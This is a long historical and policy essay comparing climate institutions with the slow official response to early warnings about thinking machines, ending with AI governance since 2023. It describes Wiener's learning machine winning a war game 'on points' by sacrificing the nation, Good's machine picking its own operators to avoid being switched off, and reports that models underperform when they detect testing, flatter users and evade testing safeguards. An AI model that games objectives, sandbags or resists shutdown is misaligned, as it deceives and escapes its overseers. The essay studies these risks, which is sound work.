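Glavovic and his colleagues consider three options for climate scientists. The first is to carry on as before. The second is to do more social science and campaigning, but according to a summary of their paper, there is no evidence that this would lead to transformative action. The third is a moratorium, in which scientists stop climate research until governments act. In their abstract, they call the moratorium "unpalatable" and the other two options untenable.

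The proposed moratorium would mainly hurt the countries on the scientists' side. A strike works when the other side wants what the strikers produce, and the governments that most oppose action on climate would be glad to receive fewer reports. In 2026, for example, Saudi Arabia and Russia have been trying to postpone the IPCC's next assessment, while small island states have been trying to speed it up. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting reports that a climate envoy from a Pacific island state afterward called the delay a "travesty", because people there need the science to save lives.

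Covid-19 is also a poor comparison. It was filling hospitals within weeks, and governments that closed schools could expect to protect their own citizens within a month. Closing coal-fired power stations costs a country money now, while the benefits come decades later and go mostly to people in other countries. Glavovic and his colleagues are right that past reports did not produce enough action, but they offer little evidence that stopping the reports would produce more.

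### Fuel producers and the cost of replacing fuel

In 1989 oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Its representatives spent the 1990s telling politicians and journalists that the science was too uncertain to justify such limits. In 1995, however, the coalition's own technical advisers acknowledged in a draft paper for members that the basic science could not be denied.

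The effect of lobbying is hard to measure, but the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated it for the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions. The bill passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), they combined lobbying records with estimates of how the bill would change each company's market value. They concluded that lobbying by supporters and opponents together had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. That is a large effect, but the bill might well have failed without any lobbying.

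Some of the most effective opponents are governments that export fuel. The members of the climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few producers can block wording that most countries want. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the European Union and Panama rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to International Business Times' *COP31 Climate Talks Are Collapsing Because Of Divisions Over Fossil Fuels* (2026). The conference ended with few meaningful commitments. In *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, blamed oil states for opposing a move away from fossil fuels, but also rich countries for blocking finance.

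Lobbying cannot be the whole explanation, because well over half of the growth in fossil emissions since 1988 came from China. The Chinese government built coal-fired power stations because coal was the cheapest way to get the electricity and steel it wanted, not because American oil companies persuaded it to. Ordinary people also resist higher fuel costs. In 2018 the French government abandoned a planned rise in fuel tax after weeks of protests by drivers.

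The effects of cost and lobbying are hard to separate, because a fuel that is expensive to replace also earns its producers a lot of money to lobby with. The timing of the recent slowdown in emissions growth suggests that cost matters more. Growth fell sharply in the decade when solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became cheap, even though opposition from fuel producers did not ease and the United States twice left the Paris Agreement. Opponents of climate policy in government can still do damage. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, by far the largest increase of any country, as electricity demand grew and coal power recovered, according to UN figures that Borenstein reports.

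### The ozone layer as a control case

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Within five years they replaced that target with a complete phase-out, which rich countries were to finish by 1996. Production has since fallen by about 99%.

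The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. At its worst in 2025, the Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, a deficit more than a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). Weather made the 2026 hole worse, but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, considers the long-term recovery on track. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that full recovery could slip by up to a decade, towards the 2070s, partly because ozone-destroying chemicals that factories still use as raw materials are leaking.

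The ozone convention of 1985 imposed no limits either, so a weak start does not explain why climate treaties did worse. Ozone scientists also relied on research and official assessments just as climate scientists did, so too much faith in science does not explain the difference. Governments signed the ozone protocol before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic hole, when the science was less certain than the science on carbon dioxide was by the time of Kyoto.

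CFC producers and fossil fuel producers both opposed limits, but the opposition to ozone rules collapsed. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, fought regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the substitutes. A coal-mining company has no comparable product to switch to.

The costs were also on a different scale. World production of CFCs was about a million tonnes a year, whereas people emit 38 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year, and fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The exact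 figures depend on how one values a life, but the estimated benefits are many times the cost. This corresponds to a cut that costs well under 1 in the ten-country game.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compares CFC emissions under the Montreal Protocol with the path countries would have followed without it, and concludes that the treaty made a difference. Some economists have argued instead that it merely wrote down what countries would have done anyway. The treaty gave countries with less to gain good reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 rich members paid poorer ones for the cost of switching. Members could also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that bound all members, so a new scientific assessment could lead quickly to a stricter rule.

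The low cost of replacing CFCs was partly a result of policy. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search when limits looked probable. Subsidies also made solar power cheaper, but much later. The Reagan administration cut spending on solar research sharply in 1981, and large German subsidies came only after 2000. Replacing fossil fuel was expensive in 1990, but governments had done little to make it cheaper.

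Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a second comparison. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with these gases, which do not damage ozone, although some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed to phase HFCs down through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (Wang 2026, *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, Xinhua). The US Senate, which had voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. The danger was again climate change, but this time a few companies made the gases, and most had substitutes to sell.

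Two successes are not many to generalise from, and the ozone hole was also easier to picture than a slow rise in temperature. Still, the cost of the substitute and whether existing producers could profit from it best explain the difference. Enforcement is the next most important factor, because trade rules and funding helped make a cheap cut nearly universal. The design of the assessment body seems to matter least, since both problems had good assessments.

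### How the institutions have weakened

For most of the IPCC's history, its consensus rule caused little trouble. Since 2024, however, its members have failed at six in-person meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the next three reports, which cover the science of climate change, its effects, and ways to cut emissions.

The dispute is over whether the IPCC should finish all three reports before the next global stocktake ends in late 2028. The stocktake is a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports in time for it. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, arguing that haste would harm the science and make it harder for developing countries to take part (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline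 continues*).

Countries with small delegations struggle to review three long reports in quick succession, so the argument for more time is at least partly genuine. Bomzan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the technical part of the stocktake finishes in June 2028. Even the fastest proposed timetables would deliver only the first report by then. Under the four options Bomzan lists, the last report would appear between September 2028 and July 2029, a difference of ten months that governments have argued over for almost three years.

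The dispute has spread to routine business. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that members meeting in Bangkok in March 2026 could not approve the written records of their three previous meetings. Saudi Arabia warned there that delaying the timetable might put the budget at risk, and in October members failed to agree on a budget. Countries may have to plan their next steps without an agreed view on questions such as how far warming can be reversed, according to Varadhan's Reuters report, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026).

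Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 members agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, called the outcome encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group working on the first report, called the official announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Skea had said in April that finishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date will get one because they did not agree to a timetable.

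On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The US withdrawal from the UNFCCC takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2026). No other country has ever announced that it would leave the UNFCCC.

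The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, so a government that wants to withdraw just stops taking part. American officials had already missed a session in March 2025, for the first time since 1988. The larger loss is money, because the United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, around $67 million, and paid nothing in 2025. Universities and charities have covered some of the gap. Although 55 people writing the next reports work at American institutions, the American government will have no say over the wording.

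Several experts told Carbon Brief that leaving the convention would change little, since the administration had already stopped funding it, reporting emissions and attending meetings. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, was more concerned about the effect on the talks, because the United States had often brokered compromises between other countries. A later president could reverse the withdrawals from both the convention and the IPCC. The Senate approved the convention 92–0 in 1992, and lawyers disagree about whether that vote would still count or whether rejoining would need a new two-thirds majority. The United States could return to the IPCC just by sending a delegation.

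## Warnings about thinking machines, compared at the same age

Climate institutions have done badly measured against what scientists asked for in 1988. They may look better beside the response to warnings about thinking machines, which date from the same period as the early climate warnings. Between 1951 and 1970 three mathematicians, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, spoke and wrote about machines that might come to think better than people and escape human control. Revelle's 1957 paper neither described serious harm nor asked anyone to prevent it, and the mathematicians' statements need to be checked for both.

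### Turing on the radio

Turing had helped to break German codes during the Second World War and then designed one of the first British computers. In May 1951 he gave a BBC radio talk called "Can Digital Computers Think?", in which he said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He expected our species to feel "greatly humbled" even if people could keep such machines in their place by switching them off at the right times. He compared this with the chance of pigs or rats overtaking us, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. Turing said the danger from machines, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

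Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

A danger that might take a thousand years to arrive is hardly urgent, and Turing did not ask his listeners to act on it. He was probably also teasing them. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2018) argues that he satirised both hopes and fears about computers. For example, he told newspapers that a machine could write a sonnet but that another machine would appreciate it better. By the test applied to Revelle, Turing made a prediction with a caution attached.

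Few people heard the May talk. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) puts the usual audience for a talk on the highbrow Third Programme at around 90,000. Turing was one of five computer pioneers in the series, and the others repeatedly assured listeners that the new machines were not "electronic brains". Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, said that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". The one review Jones found was by a critic who disliked the idea of a thinking machine only because he thought it misused the word "think", not because it frightened him.

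### Wiener's argument

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the journal *Science* published the lecture in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and so become "both effective and dangerous".

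His main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). Such a program scores each possible move by adding up several factors:

score = w1 × pieces gained + w2 × mobility + w3 × command of the board + …

In the simplest programs the weights w1, w2 and w3 never change. Between games, a learning program uses its record of wins and losses to calculate which weights would have fitted the wins best. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a program could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but could no longer predict how the machine would weigh them. Wiener concluded that such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

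Wiener then explained why an off switch might not be enough. A machine works much faster than the people supervising it, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. Even if they can stop it, they may not know when to do so. This answers Turing's remark about cutting the power at strategic moments, though Wiener did not mention Turing.

Finally, Wiener advised making sure, before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt, that its purpose is the one people "really desire". A bottle plant programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realises he should have stopped it. A learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons would have to train on war games, since a real war would leave nobody to learn from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might secure a "nominal victory on points"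 by sacrificing the nation's survival.

This meets the first half of the definition of a warning more fully than anything Revelle had published by 1957. Wiener also meant to alarm people. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, where he describes deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new machines. He meets the second half less fully. He cautioned against assuming that faster progress is always better, and ended by asking people to use their full imagination to see where new powers might lead. But he proposed no institute, rule or budget, so the lecture gave officials little to act on.

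### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the best-known checkers program that learned. Wiener's claim that programmers had lost full control of such machines therefore applied to him, and four months later he published a refutation in *Science*. Its central passage is quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that somebody has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is also an illusion.

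The danger Wiener described does not require a machine with a will, so it remains even though Samuel was right that his program wanted nothing. The genies in the stories Wiener cited do harm because they carry out wishes to the letter, and the bottle factory obeys its instructions exactly. The harm could come about through what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions". A machine told to win a war game on points might use the rules its programmer wrote to derive the intermediate aim of sacrificing a city, which the programmer had never thought of. Turing had made the same distinction on the radio nine years earlier, saying that a machine does only what we order it to do, but that we do not necessarily know what the consequences of our orders will be.

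Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an audience of social scientists that the new field was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, called Wiener's later worry an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. Samuel preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had thought computers too simple to be dangerous in themselves and expected them to embody only "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Yet Samuel knew by 1981 that Wiener's assumption about their simplicity was wrong. In the same commentary he faults the earlier Wiener for underestimating computers, and marvels at chips about to hold a million circuit elements on a square centimetre.

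Samuel's employer sold computers and had reason to want customers not to fear them, just as Teller and Weinberg, who promoted nuclear power, had reason to talk about carbon dioxide. These interests do not make any of them wrong. An official in 1960 would have cared more that the leading expert on learning programs had publicly rejected the warning.

### Good's papers, and the association he asked for

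Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

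Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* (an extract from a book on AI risk) notes that discussions of the subject nearly always include this argument. They often omit the opening sentence of Good's 1965 paper, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early. Most of the paper is a theory of how brains store memory and meaning, which Good thought designers would need. He was urging people to build the machine, with a proviso about control. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence should read "extinction".

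Good had sounded more worried in a 1959 lecture, six years before his famous paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes him on whether an explosion of machine design would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good said it would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

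His clearest warning, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), appeared in the first issue of an environmental journal. It predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and asked for an association to deal with the dangers. Good argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so large that it was not too early to prepare. He also considered whether people could switch the machine off, and wrote that it could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men who would not fear for their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. He therefore thought people should watch a machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians.

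In 1970, Good hoped that "the implications and the safeguards will have been thoroughly discussed" by 1980. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought*, they were not. His request was modest, but it is the closest any of the three men came to calling for an assessment body. It was also the first warning about machines to combine a description of the danger with a specific request, much as the 1965 warning was for carbon dioxide. However, the 1965 request came from a panel the American president had appointed, while Good was speaking for himself.

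### The worry that governments did take up

Governments did respond to one fear about machines in these years, that they would take people's jobs. Wiener had helped to start that alarm too. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces a passage in which he describes finding union officials "totally unprepared" for the larger questions automation would raise. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, that factories without workers were coming and would cause disastrous unemployment.

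Congress examined automation early. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee on the Economic Report (1955) held hearings and reported its findings and recommendations that November. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes the main union federation's campaign for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, while Reuther preferred a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace men with machines. In 1962, thirteen years after Wiener's letter, Congress passed a law to pay for retraining workers whose skills had become obsolete. The worry about jobs had therefore reached the fifth level, a measure that costs somebody.

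Public alarm peaked in 1964. That spring a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum arguing that automation was breaking the link between work and income. More than five hundred newspapers and magazines covered it within about a year, according to Modern Age. The official reply, included in the Ad Hoc Committee's *The Triple Revolution* (1964), pointed to a commission the president had already asked Congress to create. Johnson had proposed it on 9 March in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), citing "loss of jobs, and the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". A U.S. Senate committee heard some 26 witnesses on the general subject before the Senate took up one version of the bill to create the commission.

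The fourteen members of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the head of IBM. According to the New York Review of Books, the commission had twenty-four staff researchers and an advisory committee that included several cabinet secretaries, and its report had 1,787 pages of appendices. The commission reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", blamed unemployment mainly on weak demand, and recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs for people who could not find other work. Congress did little with these proposals. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8% by then, as Conversable Economist (2014) points out, and the alarm had mostly passed.

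Johnson's letter and the law that followed were about employment, hardship and unmet social needs. Nobody had asked the commission whether people could keep control of the machines. McGee's history of the "automation panic", *Confronting Automation*, describes an administration that turned to economists for authoritative advice. Loss of control was outside economists' field, and none of the commission's fourteen members did research on learning machines.

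The press also raised the question of control. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the October issue of the business magazine *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. But displaced workers had unions and votes, and the government published their numbers every month, while nobody had yet lost control of a thinking machine.

Officials later encountered a scenario almost identical to Wiener's and again responded to a different problem. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a learning computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it treats the war as a game to win. He asked his top general whether this could really happen. The review that followed led to a presidential directive on computer security in September 1984. The directive covered intruders getting into government computers, which is how the film's plot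 begins, but not machines that misunderstand what it means to win.

### The two records at equal ages

We compare the responses the same number of years after each warning, counting from 1957 for carbon dioxide and 1960 for machines. Both dates can be disputed, but 1960 is a fair match for 1957. In each year a respected scientist publicly described serious harm without asking the government for anything that would prevent it. Revelle did so in his testimony to Congress, and Wiener did so in *Science*. The last column compares carbon dioxide in 2023 with machines in 2026.

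| Level of response | Warning | 8 years (1965 / 1968) | 20 years (1977 / 1980) | 31 years (1988 / 1991) | 66 years (2023 / 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Carbon dioxide | A president mentions it; back pages | Patchy, alongside fear of cooling | Headlines; 58% of Americans aware | Worldwide |
| | Machines | Magazine features, novels, a film | Mostly fiction | Mostly fiction | Worldwide |
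| Funded research | Carbon dioxide | Continuous measurements | Measurements and climate models | Under $50 million a year in the US | A large international field |
| | Machines | None known on control | None known | None known | A small but growing field |
| Official assessment | Carbon dioxide | US presidential panel | National Academy panels | IPCC founded | Six full IPCC assessments |
| | Machines | Jobs only | None known | None known | National institutes, an international report |
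| Stated commitment | Carbon dioxide | None | None | Barely begun | Paris Agreement |
| | Machines | None | None | None | Declarations and company promises |
| Measures that cost or bind | Carbon dioxide | None | None | None known | Carbon taxes and many other laws |
| | Machines | None | None | None | A few laws |
| Change in the outcome | Carbon dioxide | None | None | None | Fossil emissions perhaps 5–20% lower |
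| | Machines | None | None | None | Unknown |

*Attention.* At eight years, the two subjects had received roughly similar attention. Johnson had mentioned carbon dioxide to Congress, while thinking machines had appeared in *Fortune* and, in 1968, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its murderous computer HAL. Muehlhauser's timeline also lists a 1966 book by Cade, which argued that rival powers would race to build superhuman machines and then have to let them govern. After that, the attention to machines came mostly from fiction. The highest-grossing film in the world in 1991 was *Terminator 2*, about machines exterminating humanity, so the public knew the idea well, but hardly anyone with power treated it as a policy question. In carbon dioxide's thirty-first year, by contrast, members of Congress were introducing climate bills.

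*Funded research.* Governments spent a good deal on artificial intelligence in these decades, but the money went into making machines more capable. The Pentagon's research agency gave MIT about $2 million in 1963 for a computing project that included work on AI. Nobody seems to have had a grant to study whether people could control such machines. Carbon dioxide research received only small sums, but they paid for measurements of the hazard itself, starting with Keeling's.

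*Official assessment.* American officials had received at least four expert reviews of carbon dioxide by the end of 1979. The closest equivalent for thinking machines was the automation commission, which addressed a different question. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a review of artificial intelligence by the mathematician James Lighthill, but it had asked him to assess the field's scientific progress rather than its dangers. He concluded that researchers had largely failed to deliver what they had promised, which gave officials one more reason not to worry.

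The rows for commitment, measures and outcome are empty for machines in the first thirty-one years, and nearly empty for carbon dioxide. The only entry is "barely begun", which refers to a candidate's campaign promise and a non-binding target. By year sixty-six both subjects have entries, although almost everything in the machine column dates from 2023 or later. The last cell, the outcome for machines, is "unknown" because nobody has a unit for the risk of losing control. Climate researchers can compare emissions with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been, but no such series exists for machines.

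### How much of the contrast is hindsight

Writers often mention the two warnings together, but few seem to have compared them in detail. Muehlhauser's timeline stops in 1993 and does not mention climate. AI researchers looking for precedents have more often studied nuclear weapons and genetic engineering. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might prove more urgent than climate change, and that it is at least easy to say what people should do about climate change, which is to stop burning carbon. His comparison is about remedies today and doesn't settle how the early warnings fared.

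Hindsight may well have produced most of the contrast. Quotations come to sound more like warnings as people repeat them. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls Turing's remarks a "warning" and quotes him on the new danger that can give us anxiety, but leaves out the words "remote" and "within the next millennium". Later writers likewise credit Revelle with a warning because of his sentence about an experiment. Readers also find what they already believe in older texts. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* picks out passages in Wiener that overlap strikingly with what members of that forum had been discussing. The overlap is real, but the poster already had a modern list of worries to compare with Wiener's.

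Such histories leave out failed predictions. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that scores such forecasts, lists his forecast as wrong. Other forecasts from the time were more accurate. Some of Wiener's friends expected machines to play master chess within 10 to 25 years of his lecture, and a computer first earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983, 24 years after the lecture.

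The institutions that governments founded later distort this comparison the most. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988, so readers today see the 1957 paper as the start of something. They founded nothing comparable for machines until recently, so Wiener seems to have foreseen the problem and been ignored. In the thirty-first year after each warning, no government was limiting carbon dioxide to protect the climate or limiting machines because of their intelligence. Anyone who says that governments acted on the climate warning but ignored the one about machines is therefore wrong about the climate warning for those years.

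But hindsight cannot explain the rows for research and assessment, because the budgets and reports were dated at the time. By 1979 scientists had twenty-one years of carbon dioxide measurements and an estimate, with a range, of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The warnings about machine risk came from three or four authors and included no numbers. When politicians finally took an interest in the climate in 1988, they had research to assess, and they signed a convention four years later.

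The people who gave the warnings differed too. Revelle ran a research institution and chaired official panels on carbon dioxide. Turing died in 1954, and Wiener died in March 1964, nine days after Johnson's letter. Good lived until 2009 but never built a research group around the question.

Moving both starting dates together changes the comparison less than one might expect. The first specific requests came in 1965 for carbon dioxide and 1970 for machine risk. Twenty-three years after those dates, carbon dioxide had an international panel, while machine risk had a mailing list and a few essays. The gap closes only if the count starts when the evidence became strong. Nine years passed between the Charney report and the IPCC, and also between Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger to a wide audience, and the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety in 2023.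 But a book of philosophy is weaker evidence than a set of climate models, so this pairing makes the case against the climate response look stronger than it is.

### Whether neglect was reasonable

The machines that Turing, Wiener and Good described did not exist, and for decades nobody knew how to build one. Burden et al. (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, call most thinking on the subject before 2000 "extremely speculative", and quote Turing's 1950 admission that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. A government programme on machine control in 1960 could have studied only simple programs, such as one that played checkers. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, was already in the air in 1957, and anyone with the right instrument could measure it.

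The harm from thinking machines was decades away, which excuses governments for not regulating them but is a weaker excuse for not investigating them. The harm from carbon dioxide was also decades away in 1957, and the response that proved most valuable was cheap. Good's association would have cost very little. Researchers could even have run experiments, such as training a checkers program on a score that differed slightly from winning and recording what it did. Good's argument that a small chance of an enormous consequence deserves some thought applies to many remote dangers, and no government can investigate them all, but few of the others had prompted warnings from scientists of Turing's and Wiener's standing.

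In 1965, the year of Good's paper, the engineer Gordon Moore pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Like Keeling's record, the count kept rising for decades. But it measured only the hardware's power, and nobody could say how much power thinking required, whereas physicists could at least estimate how much a given rise in carbon dioxide would warm the air.

Delay probably also did less harm with machines than with the climate. Some of the carbon dioxide that people emitted in 1970 is still in the air, but the computers of 1970 have been scrapped and left no hazard. The delay instead used up time for research. How much that matters depends on whether lessons from the programs of the 1970s would have applied to today's neural networks, which work very differently.

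## What has been built for AI since 2023, and how much of it binds anyone

In November 2023, sixty-three years after *Science* published Wiener's lecture, the British government invited ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

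Since 2023, governments have set up panels and testing institutes, signed several declarations and passed a few laws. European officials can now make a company withdraw a model from sale. But neither the European law nor the American state laws require a company to get permission before training one.

### Attention and research

Official interest in the risks of AI has fluctuated. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, says that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised" at the Paris summit of February 2025. The opening speaker told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, and people who wanted to talk about security threats had to meet in hotels around the city. Risk was back on the official agenda by late 2026. The UN Security Council discussed AI in September and again on 24 November,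 when Secretary-General António Guterres called for common safety baselines for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Governments also pay for some research. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded around the time of the Bletchley summit, has about £66 million a year for research and model testing. Adjusted for inflation, that is a little over half of the higher estimates of what the US government spent directly on global warming in the 1980s.

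### Official assessment

The governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, to lead a review of the science. The review became the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide the final text.

The UN General Assembly created a second assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for global warming. Euronews (2026) reports that several UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 places and that members serve for three years. Two members are Chinese and two are American, although the US government opposed the appointments and called the panel a "significant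 overreach of the UN's mandate".

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and governments do not approve their wording. This allowed the panel to publish a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly confirmed its members, whereas the IPCC needed about two years for its first report. The arrangement also means that no government has accepted the findings, so a government could dismiss them as the US Department of Energy dismissed the Villach report.

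The panel may publish an annual report and shorter briefs on particular topics. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The resolution that created the panel excludes military matters from its remit, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons. Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) describes the July report as a foundation for a first comprehensive report. The next annual report is due in 2027, when the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva in July, moves to New York.

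The companies that build frontier models largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that the companies choose to share. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders must test, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on "developer goodwill". Some companies have held back models that exceeded their risk thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody outside verifies them.

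Better tests would not entirely solve the problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then underperform. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It rated developers' ability to prevent misuse as insufficient even for models they keep on their own computers, and as almost nil for models that anyone can download. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

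These findings are not fully independent of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel cites his earlier report for several of its conclusions, including the one about goodwill.

The panel's language has also drawn criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that it describes chatbots as having "developed" a habit of flattery, when companies trained them in ways that encouraged it and then released them. He points out that the IPCC plainly attributes global warming to human activity. He is right about the wording, but the panel also reported that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and that those firms decide on safeguards and release, so readers can work out who is responsible.

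### Pledges

UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying, when the panel's report came out, "We can no longer say we did not know." By then governments and companies had been making promises for almost three years.

Companies made the strongest promise on paper. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The commitment covers development as well as release, which hardly any law does. But each company defines "intolerable" for itself, and nobody can enforce the promise.

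Governments' own declarations have been vaguer. In February 2025, 58 countries called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025). In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission took a sharper tone, jointly calling for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The text of that declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites recent cases of AI systems getting round testing safeguards as a reason for concern.

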